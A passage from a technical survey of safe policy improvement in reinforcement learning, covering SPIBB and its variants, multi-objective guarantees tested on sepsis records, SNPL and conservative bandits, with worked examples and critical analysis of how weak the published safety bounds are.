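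They tested the bounds on Mountain Car, a problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The capped bound never led to a change of policy with 50 runs, but it produced an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the search used mixtures. When they repeated the procedure, collecting new runs with each accepted policy, the bootstrap could guarantee improvement after as few as 50 runs.

In this repeated version, fewer than 0.6% of the accepted policies on Mountain Car fell below the required return, although the user had allowed 5%. No accepted policy fell short on a small grid or in a marketing simulation built from a company's data. The marketing results come from only ten trials, too few to confirm a 5% limit. The repeated version also reused old test runs that had influenced later candidates, so its guarantee strictly covers only the first change of policy.

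Reserving four fifths of the data for the test leaves little for learning. *SNPL* (2025), which also handles several measures, learns and tests policies together. It narrows the candidates in a way that limits how much the choice depends on the data, then corrects the confidence bounds for the remaining dependence. If no candidate passes, it returns the reference policy.

### Comparing policies in the same possible world

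A test of the whole policy may reject a candidate that is clearly better in some states because the data say too little about others. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, combine the two policies state by state instead. They estimate the transition probabilities $\hat P$ from the data and consider every possible world, meaning every set of transition probabilities $P$ that satisfies

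$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le e(s,a).$$

The error limit $e(s,a)$ shrinks with more records of action $a$ in state $s$. If the limits are set correctly, the set $\Xi$ of possible worlds contains the real one with high probability.

A cautious test that accepts a new policy only if its worst return in any possible world is at least as high as the reference's best can reject a policy that does better in every world. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through the same state, whose outcome is uncertain, but the new policy earns one more point before getting there.

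| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −10 | 10 |
| New policy | −9 | 11 |

The new policy is better by 1 in either world. It still fails the cautious test, because its worst return of −9 is below the reference's best return of 10. Even the reference would fail this test against itself. The test is flawed because it compares the new policy's return in one world with the reference's return in another, when both would operate in the same world.

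Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the largest improvement that holds in every world:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\Xi}\big[J(\pi,P)-J(\pi_0,P)\big].$$

The regret in the paper's title is the amount by which a policy falls short of the reference. Measured against itself, the reference scores zero in every world in $\Xi$, so the policy with the highest worst-case score can't score below zero in any of them. If $\Xi$ contains the real world, that policy is at least as good as the reference.

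The solution may have to choose at random. Another of the paper's examples has two actions and two possible worlds.

| Choice | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the two actions improves on the reference in only one world, so neither guarantees an improvement on its own. Choosing between them at random improves expected return by half a point in both worlds.

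Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. For a single policy, finding the worst world is easy. Lowering the value of one state never raises the value of another, so the worst case can be worked out state by state. But the worst world for the difference between two policies has to make the new policy do badly and the reference do well. Where both policies take the same action, they face the same transition probabilities. The worst probabilities for that state depend on how often each policy reaches it and what each does next, so they also depend on the probabilities chosen for other states. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a solver for it could also determine whether a logical formula can be made true.

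The difficulty disappears if the analyst knows exactly what happens when the reference acts. The reference's return is then the same in every world, so only the new policy's worst case matters. Petrik and colleagues assume this in their practical algorithm even when it isn't quite true, arguing that data from the reference usually show the effects of its own actions well. In a simulation of customers using a website, the algorithm improved on the reference even with few samples, whereas trusting the estimated model could give a much worse policy.

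The shortcut weakens the guarantee, because the real world may lie outside the narrowed set. Laroche and colleagues also point out that if the reference policy takes each action at least some of the time, the algorithm uses the estimated model as if it had no error anywhere.

### Copying the reference where data are scarce

SPIBB, the algorithm that Laroche and colleagues propose, avoids the search over possible worlds by counting records. Its name stands for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping". Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and let $N_\wedge$ be a threshold that the user chooses. The new policy must satisfy

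$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever } N(s,a)<N_\wedge.$$

The algorithm starts from the reference policy and estimates the value of each action in a model built from the data. In each state, it leaves the probabilities of actions that are rare in the data unchanged and gives all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

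Laroche and colleagues illustrate one update with four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Reference | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best but has too few records for SPIBB to raise its probability. SPIBB also leaves the probability of action 1 unchanged for the same reason, although that action looks worst. The variant in the last column can lower the probability of rarely recorded actions but not raise it. This variant usually did better in the experiments, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

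The proof treats each stretch in which the policy copies the reference as a single long action. The reference produced the data, so the records show where such stretches lead, even if they contain little about each rare action within them. Only the well-recorded choices then need accurate estimates. Let $\hat J$ be return in the estimated model, and let $G_{\max}$ be the largest possible return. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

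$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)-\frac{4G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The right-hand side is the improvement the model predicts minus an allowance for error.

### How many records the theorem demands

One of the paper's test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four actions. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the far corner, and $\gamma=0.95$. The reference earns 0.4 and the best policy earns 0.6. Suppose the designer wants an error allowance of at most 0.1, with $\delta=0.05$. The logarithm is then 25.6, and the required threshold is

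$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\times25.6}{0.1^2\times0.05^2}\approx 33\text{ million}.$$

SPIBB would need this many records of an action in a given state before it could change that action's probability. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the 4 in the theorem could be a 2, which would reduce the number to about 8 million.

The main experiments used thresholds between 5 and 20. With a threshold of 20, the error allowance is 128, but all returns in this problem lie between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the policies tested.

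Much of the required count comes from the term $2^{|\mathcal S|}$, which makes the count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) instead divides the permitted error among individual transitions, allowing each one $\delta/(2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2)$. In the grid, the logarithm of the inverse of this number is 12.9, and using it in place of 25.6 in the calculation above would halve the count to about 17 million. With 1,000 states, the same change would divide the count by about 35. In both cases, the count would remain far above the thresholds in the experiments.

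### What happened with low thresholds

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each setting of the grid experiment. They report the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%, which shows how badly an unlucky user would fare. Trusting the estimated model improved on the reference policy on average, but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with very large data sets. SPIBB's average over the worst 1% of runs stayed above the reference policy's performance, except for slight losses when both the threshold and the data set were very small. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was more cautious but still came close to the best policy on large data sets.

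Other cautious methods fared worse. One that maximises return in the worst possible environment learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never tried to reach the goal. Another, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty from the reward of rare actions. It worked well on average with a penalty setting of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like a learner with no protection, and at 0.004 it ignored the goal.

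In a separate experiment on randomly generated problems with 50 states, the results depended heavily on the quality of the reference. When the reference was poor, trusting the model was both better on average and safer, while SPIBB kept the bad behaviour for too long on small data sets. When the reference was already 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A policy counted as safe even if it lost half as much as the reference could have gained, which in this case would put it 85% of the way to the best policy.

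The proof requires data collected with the reference policy. When Laroche and colleagues collected the grid data with random actions instead, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 runs.

Another experiment combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the same state rarely recurs, and the algorithm counts similar states instead. Across 300 training runs, the network without SPIBB did worse than the reference on average and had the lowest possible score in its worst tenth of runs. SPIBB improved on the reference's average with thresholds of 1 or more, and on its worst tenth with thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem doesn't apply to these approximate counts.

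These results are good evidence that copying the reference prevents disasters, but they don't show which threshold a hospital should use. The researchers could compare thresholds because they could see the true return of every policy in simulation. A hospital with only records can't do that, and the theorem's value of 33 million doesn't help it choose.

### A budget for uncertain changes

SPIBB treats an action with 9 records very differently from one with 10 if the threshold is 10. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget $\varepsilon$ for each state:

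$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The error $e(s,a)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, so changing the probability of a rare action uses more of the budget. If the budget is 1 and the error is 0.35 for an action with 100 records and 1.73 for one with 4, the policy can move at most 48 percentage points of probability from the common action to the rare one. Between two actions with 100 records each, moving all the probability would use only 0.70 of the budget, so the budget sets no effective limit.

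The faster of the paper's two algorithms moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action that offers the largest gain in value per unit of error. It continues until it has used up the budget or only the best action remains. In the random problems with a strong reference, this soft version did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It also did better on the helicopter task.

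### The flaw in the safety proof and its repair

Nadjahi and colleagues' main safety theorem for these algorithms assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one step to the next. If an action has error $e$, the average error at the next step must be at most $\kappa e$, for some constant $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$. This seems plausible because an action recorded often should lead to states that are also recorded often.

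Scholl and colleagues refute the assumption with a simple problem in which a single action leads from one state to $n$ final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state and there are four final states, each final state has about 25 visits and therefore twice the error. In general, the average error grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt n$, so the assumption fails whenever $\sqrt n>1/\gamma$. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.71, two final states are enough to violate it. They also checked the random problems from the original experiments and, with $\gamma$ above 0.6, found no combination of reference policy and data set that satisfied the assumption throughout.

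Scholl and colleagues base their repair on another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues, which doesn't need this assumption. It requires the new policy to stay within the budget and to have a non-negative average advantage over the reference in every state. The second condition applies the return test for single actions to the policy's whole mix of actions in a state. The original algorithms didn't enforce this condition, so Scholl and colleagues add it as a constraint.

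They also correct how the proof measures advantage. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its true mean, but the original proof applied it to values calculated from the estimated model, which aren't averages of independent samples. The repaired algorithm instead uses the average return that followed each action in the records, and treats those returns as independent.

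In 10,000 trials on the random problems, the repaired algorithm did almost as well as the original. The researchers also tested it on a simulated boat that gets more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall, but starts again if it goes over. The best SPIBB method on both tasks was a version without a proof, which counts only increases in the probability of uncertain actions against its budget. Methods that penalise uncertain actions tended to have higher average returns, while those that restrict the policy were safer when data were scarce.

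The repair makes the proof valid, but the guarantee is still empty at the settings used in these experiments. Scholl and colleagues set $\delta=1$, so the theorem's result is guaranteed to hold only with a probability of at least zero. On the random problems they used a budget of 2 with $\gamma=0.95$, which would permit a loss of 40 times the largest possible return.

### When the reference is itself an estimate

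High-confidence policy improvement, robust baseline regret and both versions of SPIBB require a known reference policy. A hospital has to estimate its doctors' policy instead, for example by counting how often they chose each treatment in each recorded state. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* proves bounds for SPIBB and its soft version with an estimated reference. It supports these bounds with tests on random problems. Scholl and colleagues list this paper among those that repeat the original safety claim, so its proof for the soft version inherits the flawed assumption. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a known reference but notes that an estimate can replace it.

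An error in estimating the recorded behaviour can matter more for importance sampling than for SPIBB. Suppose doctors give a drug to 2% of patients in some state, but it appears in the records once in ten visits, so the estimate is 10%. If the new policy gives the drug half the time, the correct importance weight is 25, but the analyst calculates 5. Over many steps, such errors multiply. SPIBB would copy the 10%, a change of 8 percentage points in a state that rarely occurs. If the drug never appears in the records for that state, SPIBB's policy will never use it there.

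The estimate for a state improves with more visits to it, so the largest errors tend to occur in states the reference policy seldom reaches. These states usually have little effect on average return, but in a hospital they may include the emergencies when an unusual treatment is most needed.

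## Guaranteeing every objective at once from recorded data

A hospital that wants better survival without extra harm needs a guarantee that covers both. If it applies a single-return method to survival alone, the new policy can do more harm without breaking the guarantee. Satija and colleagues therefore require a policy to hold up on every objective together. Their condition for one return and one cost extends to any number of objectives $d$. With costs treated as negative rewards, and $J_k$ as the return on objective $k$, it becomes

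$$\Pr\big(J_k(\pi)-J_k(\pi_0)>-\zeta\ \text{ for every } k\ \big|\ \mathcal D\big)>1-\delta.$$

As before, $\zeta$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error.

### Sharing the error probability

The simplest way to meet a joint requirement is to divide the permitted error equally among the objectives. With two objectives and $\delta=0.1$, each comparison may be wrong 5% of the time.

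This division costs very little in MO-SPIBB, the main method that Satija and colleagues propose. It builds on Soft-SPIBB, which limits changes to the reference where data are thin, so its error limits must already hold for every state and action at once. For the estimated reward of an action with $N(s,a)$ records, the limit is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|d}{\delta}}.$$

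With 750 states, 25 actions and $\delta=0.1$, the logarithm is 12.8 for one objective, 13.5 for two and 15.1 for ten. The limit is therefore 2.7% larger with two objectives than with one, and 8.6% larger with ten. The estimated transition probabilities need no separate allowance for each objective, because the same transitions lead to all the rewards.

### The choice MO-SPIBB makes in each state

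The user gives each objective a weight. Let $\hat Q_w(s,a)$ be the weighted sum of an action's values in a model estimated from the data, and let $\hat A_k^{\pi_0}(s,a)$ be its estimated advantage over the reference on objective $k$. In every state, MO-SPIBB solves

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi}\quad & \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_w(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon,\\ & \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A_k^{\pi_0}(s,a)\ge0\quad\text{for every } k.\end{aligned}$$

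The first condition is Soft-SPIBB's budget for uncertain changes, and the condition on the last line protects each objective separately. With a single objective, Soft-SPIBB doesn't need this last condition to improve on the reference in the estimated model. With several, a weighted sum can rise while one objective falls, so MO-SPIBB imposes the condition explicitly. By the performance difference lemma, a policy that meets it is at least as good as the reference on every objective in the estimated model.

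A made-up example with one state and three actions shows how the conditions work together. Costs are again positive numbers, and the user subtracts cost from return, weighting the two equally.

| Action | Reference probability | Estimated return | Estimated cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 10% | 14 | 4 | 0.3 |
| C | 10% | 9 | 0 | 0.3 |

The reference policy averages a return of 10.3 and a cost of 2. Action B has the best weighted score, but always choosing it would double the cost. The advantage conditions rule this out, and the best remaining policy chooses B and C half the time each. It raises the return to 11.5 and leaves the cost at 2.

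This change would need a budget $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.32. If $\varepsilon$ is only 0.08, the policy can move a quarter of the way, choosing A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The return is then 10.6, and the cost is still 2.

### A limit on losses, with no promise of a gain

Satija and colleagues' proposition states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every objective $k$ and every state $s$ satisfy

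$$V_k^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V_k^{\pi_0}(s)-\frac{\varepsilon\,v_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The right-hand side is always below the reference's value, so the proposition limits how much a policy can lose and doesn't promise that it gains anything. A method that always returned the reference would satisfy it too.

To guarantee a tolerance of $\zeta$, the user must set $\varepsilon=\zeta(1-\gamma)/v_{\max}$. In the sepsis study, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and survival scores run from −100 to 100, so a tolerance of one point requires $\varepsilon=0.0001$. With that $\varepsilon$ and $\delta=0.1$, moving 10 percentage points of probability between two equally common actions in a state would require about 108 million records of each action in that state, but the study has only 20,954 patients.

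The proof depends on earlier work on Soft-SPIBB that has since been corrected. MO-SPIBB doesn't need the assumption that Scholl and colleagues refuted, because its proposition relies on a theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues that Scholl and colleagues' correction also uses. Nadjahi and colleagues note that their algorithms meet the theorem's requirements only if they stop after one round of improvement. MO-SPIBB can run for more rounds and still meet them, because it imposes the advantage condition in every round and measures it against the original reference policy.

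The other correction matters because the theorem requires a limit on the error in each action's long-run value, but Satija and colleagues derive limits for transitions and immediate rewards. An action with 1,000 records can still have a badly estimated value if it leads to a state with only three records. MO-SPIBB calculates its advantages from the estimated model instead of the recorded returns that Scholl and colleagues use, so its published proof has a gap. Scholl and colleagues' repair should also work here if the analyst applies it to every objective.

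A repaired proof would still give a weak guarantee at realistic sample sizes. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tested the bounds of several provably safe algorithms and found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

### Testing every objective with importance weights

Satija and colleagues also extend high-confidence policy improvement, which tests a whole policy on records not used to choose it. Their version, MO-HCPI, uses importance weighting to estimate the candidate's return on each objective, then calculates a lower bound for each return with an error probability of $\delta/d$. The candidate replaces the reference only if every bound is at least as high as the reference's average return on that objective in the data.

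Extra objectives raise the data requirement more in this test. With $\delta=0.1$ and a normal approximation, the test subtracts 1.28 standard errors for one objective, 1.64 for two and 2.33 for ten. Keeping the same margin takes 65% more records with two objectives than with one, and 3.3 times as many with ten. But MO-HCPI doesn't require a finite number of states.

The version used in the experiments is less strict than the theory. It uses Student's t-test, which assumes normally distributed averages, because a bound without that assumption produced very conservative policies. It also tests ten policies on the same test data, one learned policy and nine mixtures of it with the reference, and returns the best one that passes. The proof only covers testing a single candidate. Choosing among ten could make errors up to ten times as frequent, but the real increase is probably smaller because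 the mixtures resemble each other.

### One hundred random grids

Satija and colleagues used a simulation, where they could compare every learned policy's true returns with the reference policy's. An agent must cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step that doesn't reach it. A separate measure counts the steps it spends in pits, which occupy about 30% of the squares. Each move succeeds with a probability that isn't given to the agent, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was.

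The reference policy mixes random moves with a policy that is optimal under a limit on time in pits, and the optimal policy makes up 10%, 40%, 70% or 90% of the mixture. The researchers generated 100 grids and data sets of 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 runs. Combining the grids with different weights and reference policies gave 1,200 trials for each amount of data. A trial failed if the learned policy was worse than the reference on either measure, and the target was a failure rate of at most 10%.

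Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often at every data size, because more data can't correct an objective that doesn't account for one of the measures. Adding the advantage conditions without a budget helped, but failures were still common when data were scarce. The failure rate stayed below 10% throughout for MO-HCPI and for MO-SPIBB with cautious budgets. MO-SPIBB failed more often with a budget of 1 than with 0.1. Both methods improved more on the reference policy with more data.

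With a well-chosen budget, MO-SPIBB gained more than MO-HCPI from the same data and still met the target. But the researchers chose that budget by checking true returns on one grid, which a hospital can't do. The theorem also doesn't explain the low failure rates, because with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ it allows a loss of ten times the largest possible value.

They also added more types of pit, each with its own measure. The pattern held for up to 17 objectives on ten random grids. Beyond that, both methods became very conservative, and returning the reference policy tended to be the best choice. Extra objectives barely change MO-SPIBB's error limits, but each one adds a condition in every state and leaves fewer policies to choose from.

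### The sepsis study

To apply their methods to the sepsis records, Satija and colleagues grouped 48 clinical variables into 750 states and divided time into four-hour steps. The 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Survival scores 100 and death −100. Each rare treatment, one recorded fewer than ten times for the patient's state, adds 10 to the second measure.

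The table shows average estimates over ten random divisions of the data. The clinicians scored 64.78 for survival and 13.58 for rare treatments.

| Weight on | Method | Survival | Rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | weighted sum alone | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Survival only | with advantage conditions | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| Survival only | MO-SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Survival only | MO-HCPI | 65.95 | 13.37 |
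| Both equally | weighted sum alone | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Both equally | MO-SPIBB | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| Both equally | MO-HCPI | 86.37 | 2.58 |
| Rare treatments only | weighted sum alone | 58.27 | 0.04 |
| Rare treatments only | MO-SPIBB | 76.07 | 0.07 |
| Rare treatments only | MO-HCPI | 76.54 | 0.09 |

With the weight on survival alone, MO-SPIBB kept the rare-treatment score slightly below the clinicians', but raised survival by only 1.33 points.

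MO-HCPI's apparent gain of 1.17 in the same case is probably not real. Its score of 65.95 does not vary across the ten divisions, and a second estimation method gives the same result. Elsewhere in the paper, 65.95 is the clinicians' own score on a test set. Most likely, MO-HCPI returned the clinicians' policy, and the gain came from comparing results on different test sets.

The constraints made the recommendations less aggressive. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressors. The policy trained on survival alone recommended vasopressors in 562 of those states, including large doses in 295. MO-SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93, including large doses in 47.

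Deleting rare treatments from the records worked less well than keeping them and scoring them separately. In one test, the researchers deleted every treatment that occurred fewer than 100 times in a given state, and ordinary learning then scored 11.26 for survival. The constrained approach, which kept these treatments in the data and used a separate measure for them, scored 86.75. Some treatments that doctors seldom use in a given state may be essential to a good policy.

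### Why the estimates don't show that patients would benefit

Nobody received treatment under these policies, so the researchers estimated the scores with a doubly robust method, which uses importance weights to correct a model's predictions. A weighted variant rescales those weights to make the result less erratic. The two methods lead to different conclusions about whether some policies are safer than the clinicians, as in these results for MO-SPIBB with all the weight on survival.

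| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Survival: standard | Survival: weighted variant | Rare treatments: standard | Rare treatments: weighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.11 | 66.05 | 13.42 | 13.46 |
| 0.1 | 73.70 | 71.96 | 12.30 | 13.80 |
| 1 | 84.03 | 87.11 | 15.54 | 12.17 |
| No limit | 91.62 | 92.68 | 15.18 | 13.56 |

The clinicians' rare-treatment score is 13.58. With a budget of 0.1, the policy is safer than the clinicians by the standard estimate but less safe by the variant. With a budget of 1, the reverse is true. Satija and colleagues used $\delta=1$ for MO-SPIBB in this study, so the proposition does not give any guarantee here.

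The survival estimates also look too high. Survivors stayed an average of 57 hours, or about 14 steps, and discounting over that time reduces their 100 points to about 87, which is roughly what a policy that saved everyone would score if stays kept their usual length. MO-SPIBB with equal weights is estimated at 86.77, which implies almost no deaths, although 14% of these patients died. A score of 97.68 would require every patient to survive and typically finish treatment within about nine hours. The same rough calculation gives 63 for the clinicians, close to their reported score.

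Missing information could produce estimates like these. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients whose condition looked worse in ways the records omit, the drug would appear less effective than it is, and a policy that withheld it would appear better. Grouping patients into 750 states can have a similar effect because it treats patients with different prospects as identical. Satija and colleagues warn that their results don't show the policies are ready for intensive care. Showing a benefit would require a trial, beginning with doctors' review of the recommendations.

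### Choosing and testing a policy on the same data

*SNPL* is designed for one-off decisions, such as whether to send a customer a text message. It needs known action probabilities, which a randomised experiment provides, but unlike MO-SPIBB it doesn't need data collected with the reference policy. It also avoids splitting the data between learning and testing. Testing every candidate on the full data set would avoid the split too, but with thousands of candidates the correction for multiple tests makes the bounds very wide.

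The user names a goal measure to maximise and one or more guardrail measures to protect. For each guardrail $j$, the user also sets the fraction $\tau_j$ of the reference's value that a new policy may lose. The algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(J_j(\pi)\ge(1-\tau_j)\,J_j(\pi_0)\ \text{ for every guardrail } j\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

The goal can also be a guardrail. If its $\tau_j$ is zero, the policy must, with high probability, do at least as well on the goal as the reference policy.

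SNPL works in four steps.

1. For each candidate, calculate a lower confidence bound on every guardrail and take the lowest.
2. Add random noise to this number and to the threshold of zero, and keep the candidate if it is above the threshold. Stop after keeping a set number of candidates.
3. Recalculate the bounds for the candidates that remain, using a stricter error probability.
4. Among those that pass on every guardrail, return the one with the highest estimated goal. If none passes, return the reference.

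The noise makes the selection stable, meaning that changing one person's record can only slightly change the probability of any particular selection. The chosen candidates therefore reveal little about chance patterns in the data, so the algorithm can test them on the same records with only a small correction. With the experiments' settings and a permitted error of 10%, this correction lowers the error allowed in the final test to about 8.1%. The test divides this among at most ten policies, whereas a full correction would divide 10% among all 2,949 candidates.

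The main experiment used data from a large consumer technology company, which had randomly assigned customers to one of two ways of sending text messages. The aim was to increase customer retention without letting messaging costs rise by more than 50%. The researchers kept about 13,000 observations for selection and testing, and drew repeated samples from them.

With 12,000 observations and guarantees that hold at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable replacement for the reference in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for data splitting and the full correction. Its average gain in retention was 150% larger than that of the best alternative. None of the policies it returned in these runs broke a guardrail, but the researchers had to estimate the true effects from the company's data, so some policies might still have broken one in use.

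The guarantee also does not ensure dominance, because the new policy could cost up to 50% more than the reference. To require dominance, the company would have to set both tolerances to zero.

SNPL's advantage depends on noisy data and a large set of candidates. When the signal is strong, the noise that SNPL adds is unnecessary and worsens its results. In a synthetic test with clearer effects, 2,500 candidates and 1,000 observations, SNPL replaced the reference in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the full correction. Its average gain was 0.024, while data splitting gained 0.051 using a quarter of the data for selection. With 500 candidates, the replacement rates were 19% for SNPL and 63% for the full correction.

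### How much improvement the joint guarantee gives up

In the sepsis study, with all the weight on survival, unconstrained learning had an estimated gain of 32.9 points over the clinicians. The advantage conditions reduced this by 6.1 points and the budget by another 25.5, leaving 1.3. The true loss from these constraints is probably much smaller than 31.6 points, because much of the original gain may not have been real.

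MO-SPIBB scored 86.77 for survival when the user weighted both measures equally, but only 66.11 when all the weight was on survival. A learner with no weight on rare treatments probably uses them as much as the conditions allow, so a small estimation error is enough to break the limit. The researchers needed a very tight budget to prevent this, but not with equal weights, which kept the rare-treatment score well below the clinicians'. This suggests giving some weight to every protected measure, even when the conditions already cover it.

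A safety restriction can also raise return when data are scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses recorded data and a list of unsafe states to determine which actions are safe with high probability, then improves the policy using only those actions. This restriction improved the average and worst-case performance of the methods tested, especially with little data. Removing poorly understood actions may have prevented some serious mistakes.

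Testing methods such as MO-HCPI and SNPL also miss some improvements, but for a different reason. With no tolerance, the lower confidence bound on the new policy's improvement must be at least zero on every measure. A policy that raises survival and leaves harm unchanged will usually fail, because random variation puts the lower bound on its harm reduction below zero. To pass reliably, a policy has to be clearly better on both. A small tolerance on harm avoids this, but lets harm increase by up to that amount.

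MO-SPIBB misses some improvements however much data it has, because it applies its advantage conditions in each state. Even with perfect estimates, it would leave the corridor robot going slowly everywhere, since no other mix of actions meets those conditions in either corridor. A designer who cares only about overall averages could instead apply the two conditions to the whole policy, using the linear program on the estimated model, but would then need a separate statistical test before replacing the reference.

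## Learning by trial while staying as good as the reference

Some improvements depend on actions the reference never takes, so they don't appear in its records and a learner can find them only by trying those actions. Suppose the reference earns 0.5 points per round on average and an untried action could earn anything from 0 to 1. If the action earns 0, the learner's total falls below the reference's, and the earlier data could not have ruled this out. No algorithm can therefore try unknown actions and also guarantee to match the reference at every moment. A filter that hands control to a backup has the same problem, because it must estimate an action's risk before anyone has taken it.

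Designers relax the guarantee so that the learner can experiment. They require it to collect only a share of the reward the reference would have collected so far, and they set the limit on harm above the level the reference causes.

### Saving up for an experiment

In a bandit problem, a learner makes the same kind of decision many times, and its choices don't affect later rounds. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If $\mu_a$ is the expected reward of action $a$ and $\mu_0$ is the reference's, the learner must satisfy

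$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round } t,$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ for this company. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes three steps in each round.

1. For every action, calculate a range that contains its expected reward with high probability. Propose the action with the highest upper end, which is either good or poorly known.
2. Work out the worst-case total by adding up the lower ends for all actions taken so far and for the proposed one. The reference's action counts at its known average.
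3. Take the proposed action if this total is at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$. Otherwise take the reference's action.

Suppose the reference earns 0.5 per round and $\alpha=0.2$, so the learner must earn at least 0.4 per round. There is one new action, and the upper end of its range stays above 0.5. The lower end is 0 before any trial and rises to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 after one, two and three trials.

| Round | Worst-case total if the learner tries the new action | Required total | Action taken |
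|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | reference |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | reference |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | reference |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | reference |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | new |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | reference |
| 7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | reference |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | new |
| 9 | 3.75 | 3.6 | new |
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.0 | new |

After four rounds with the reference, the learner can try the new action and still meet the requirement even if that round earns nothing. Each trial then raises the lower end of the new action's estimated reward. Earlier trials are also counted at this higher value, so the learner needs fewer reference rounds before later trials. If the new action really earns 0.7 per round, the expected total after ten rounds is 5.8, compared with 5.0 for the reference. If it earns only 0.35, the total is 4.4, below the reference but above the required 4.0.

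Real rewards are usually noisier. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the lower end of the paper's simplest range typically stays at zero for about the first 60 trials of an action that earns 0.7. Until then, the learner can use the action in no more than a share $\alpha$ of rounds, so 60 trials take about 300 rounds. At this stage the rule works much like an A/B test, in which a company sends a small percentage of its visitors to the new version.

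With $\alpha=0$, playing the reference adds nothing to the budget, so the learner could start only with actions it already knew to be at least as good as the reference.

### The price of caution

Regret is the difference between the expected total of the best action and the learner's own expected total. For $n$ rounds and $K$ alternatives to the reference, Wu and colleagues prove that with high probability

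$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right),$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The term $\sqrt{nKL}$ is the regret of a standard learner without the constraint, and the rest is the price of caution. Halving $\alpha$ doubles this price.

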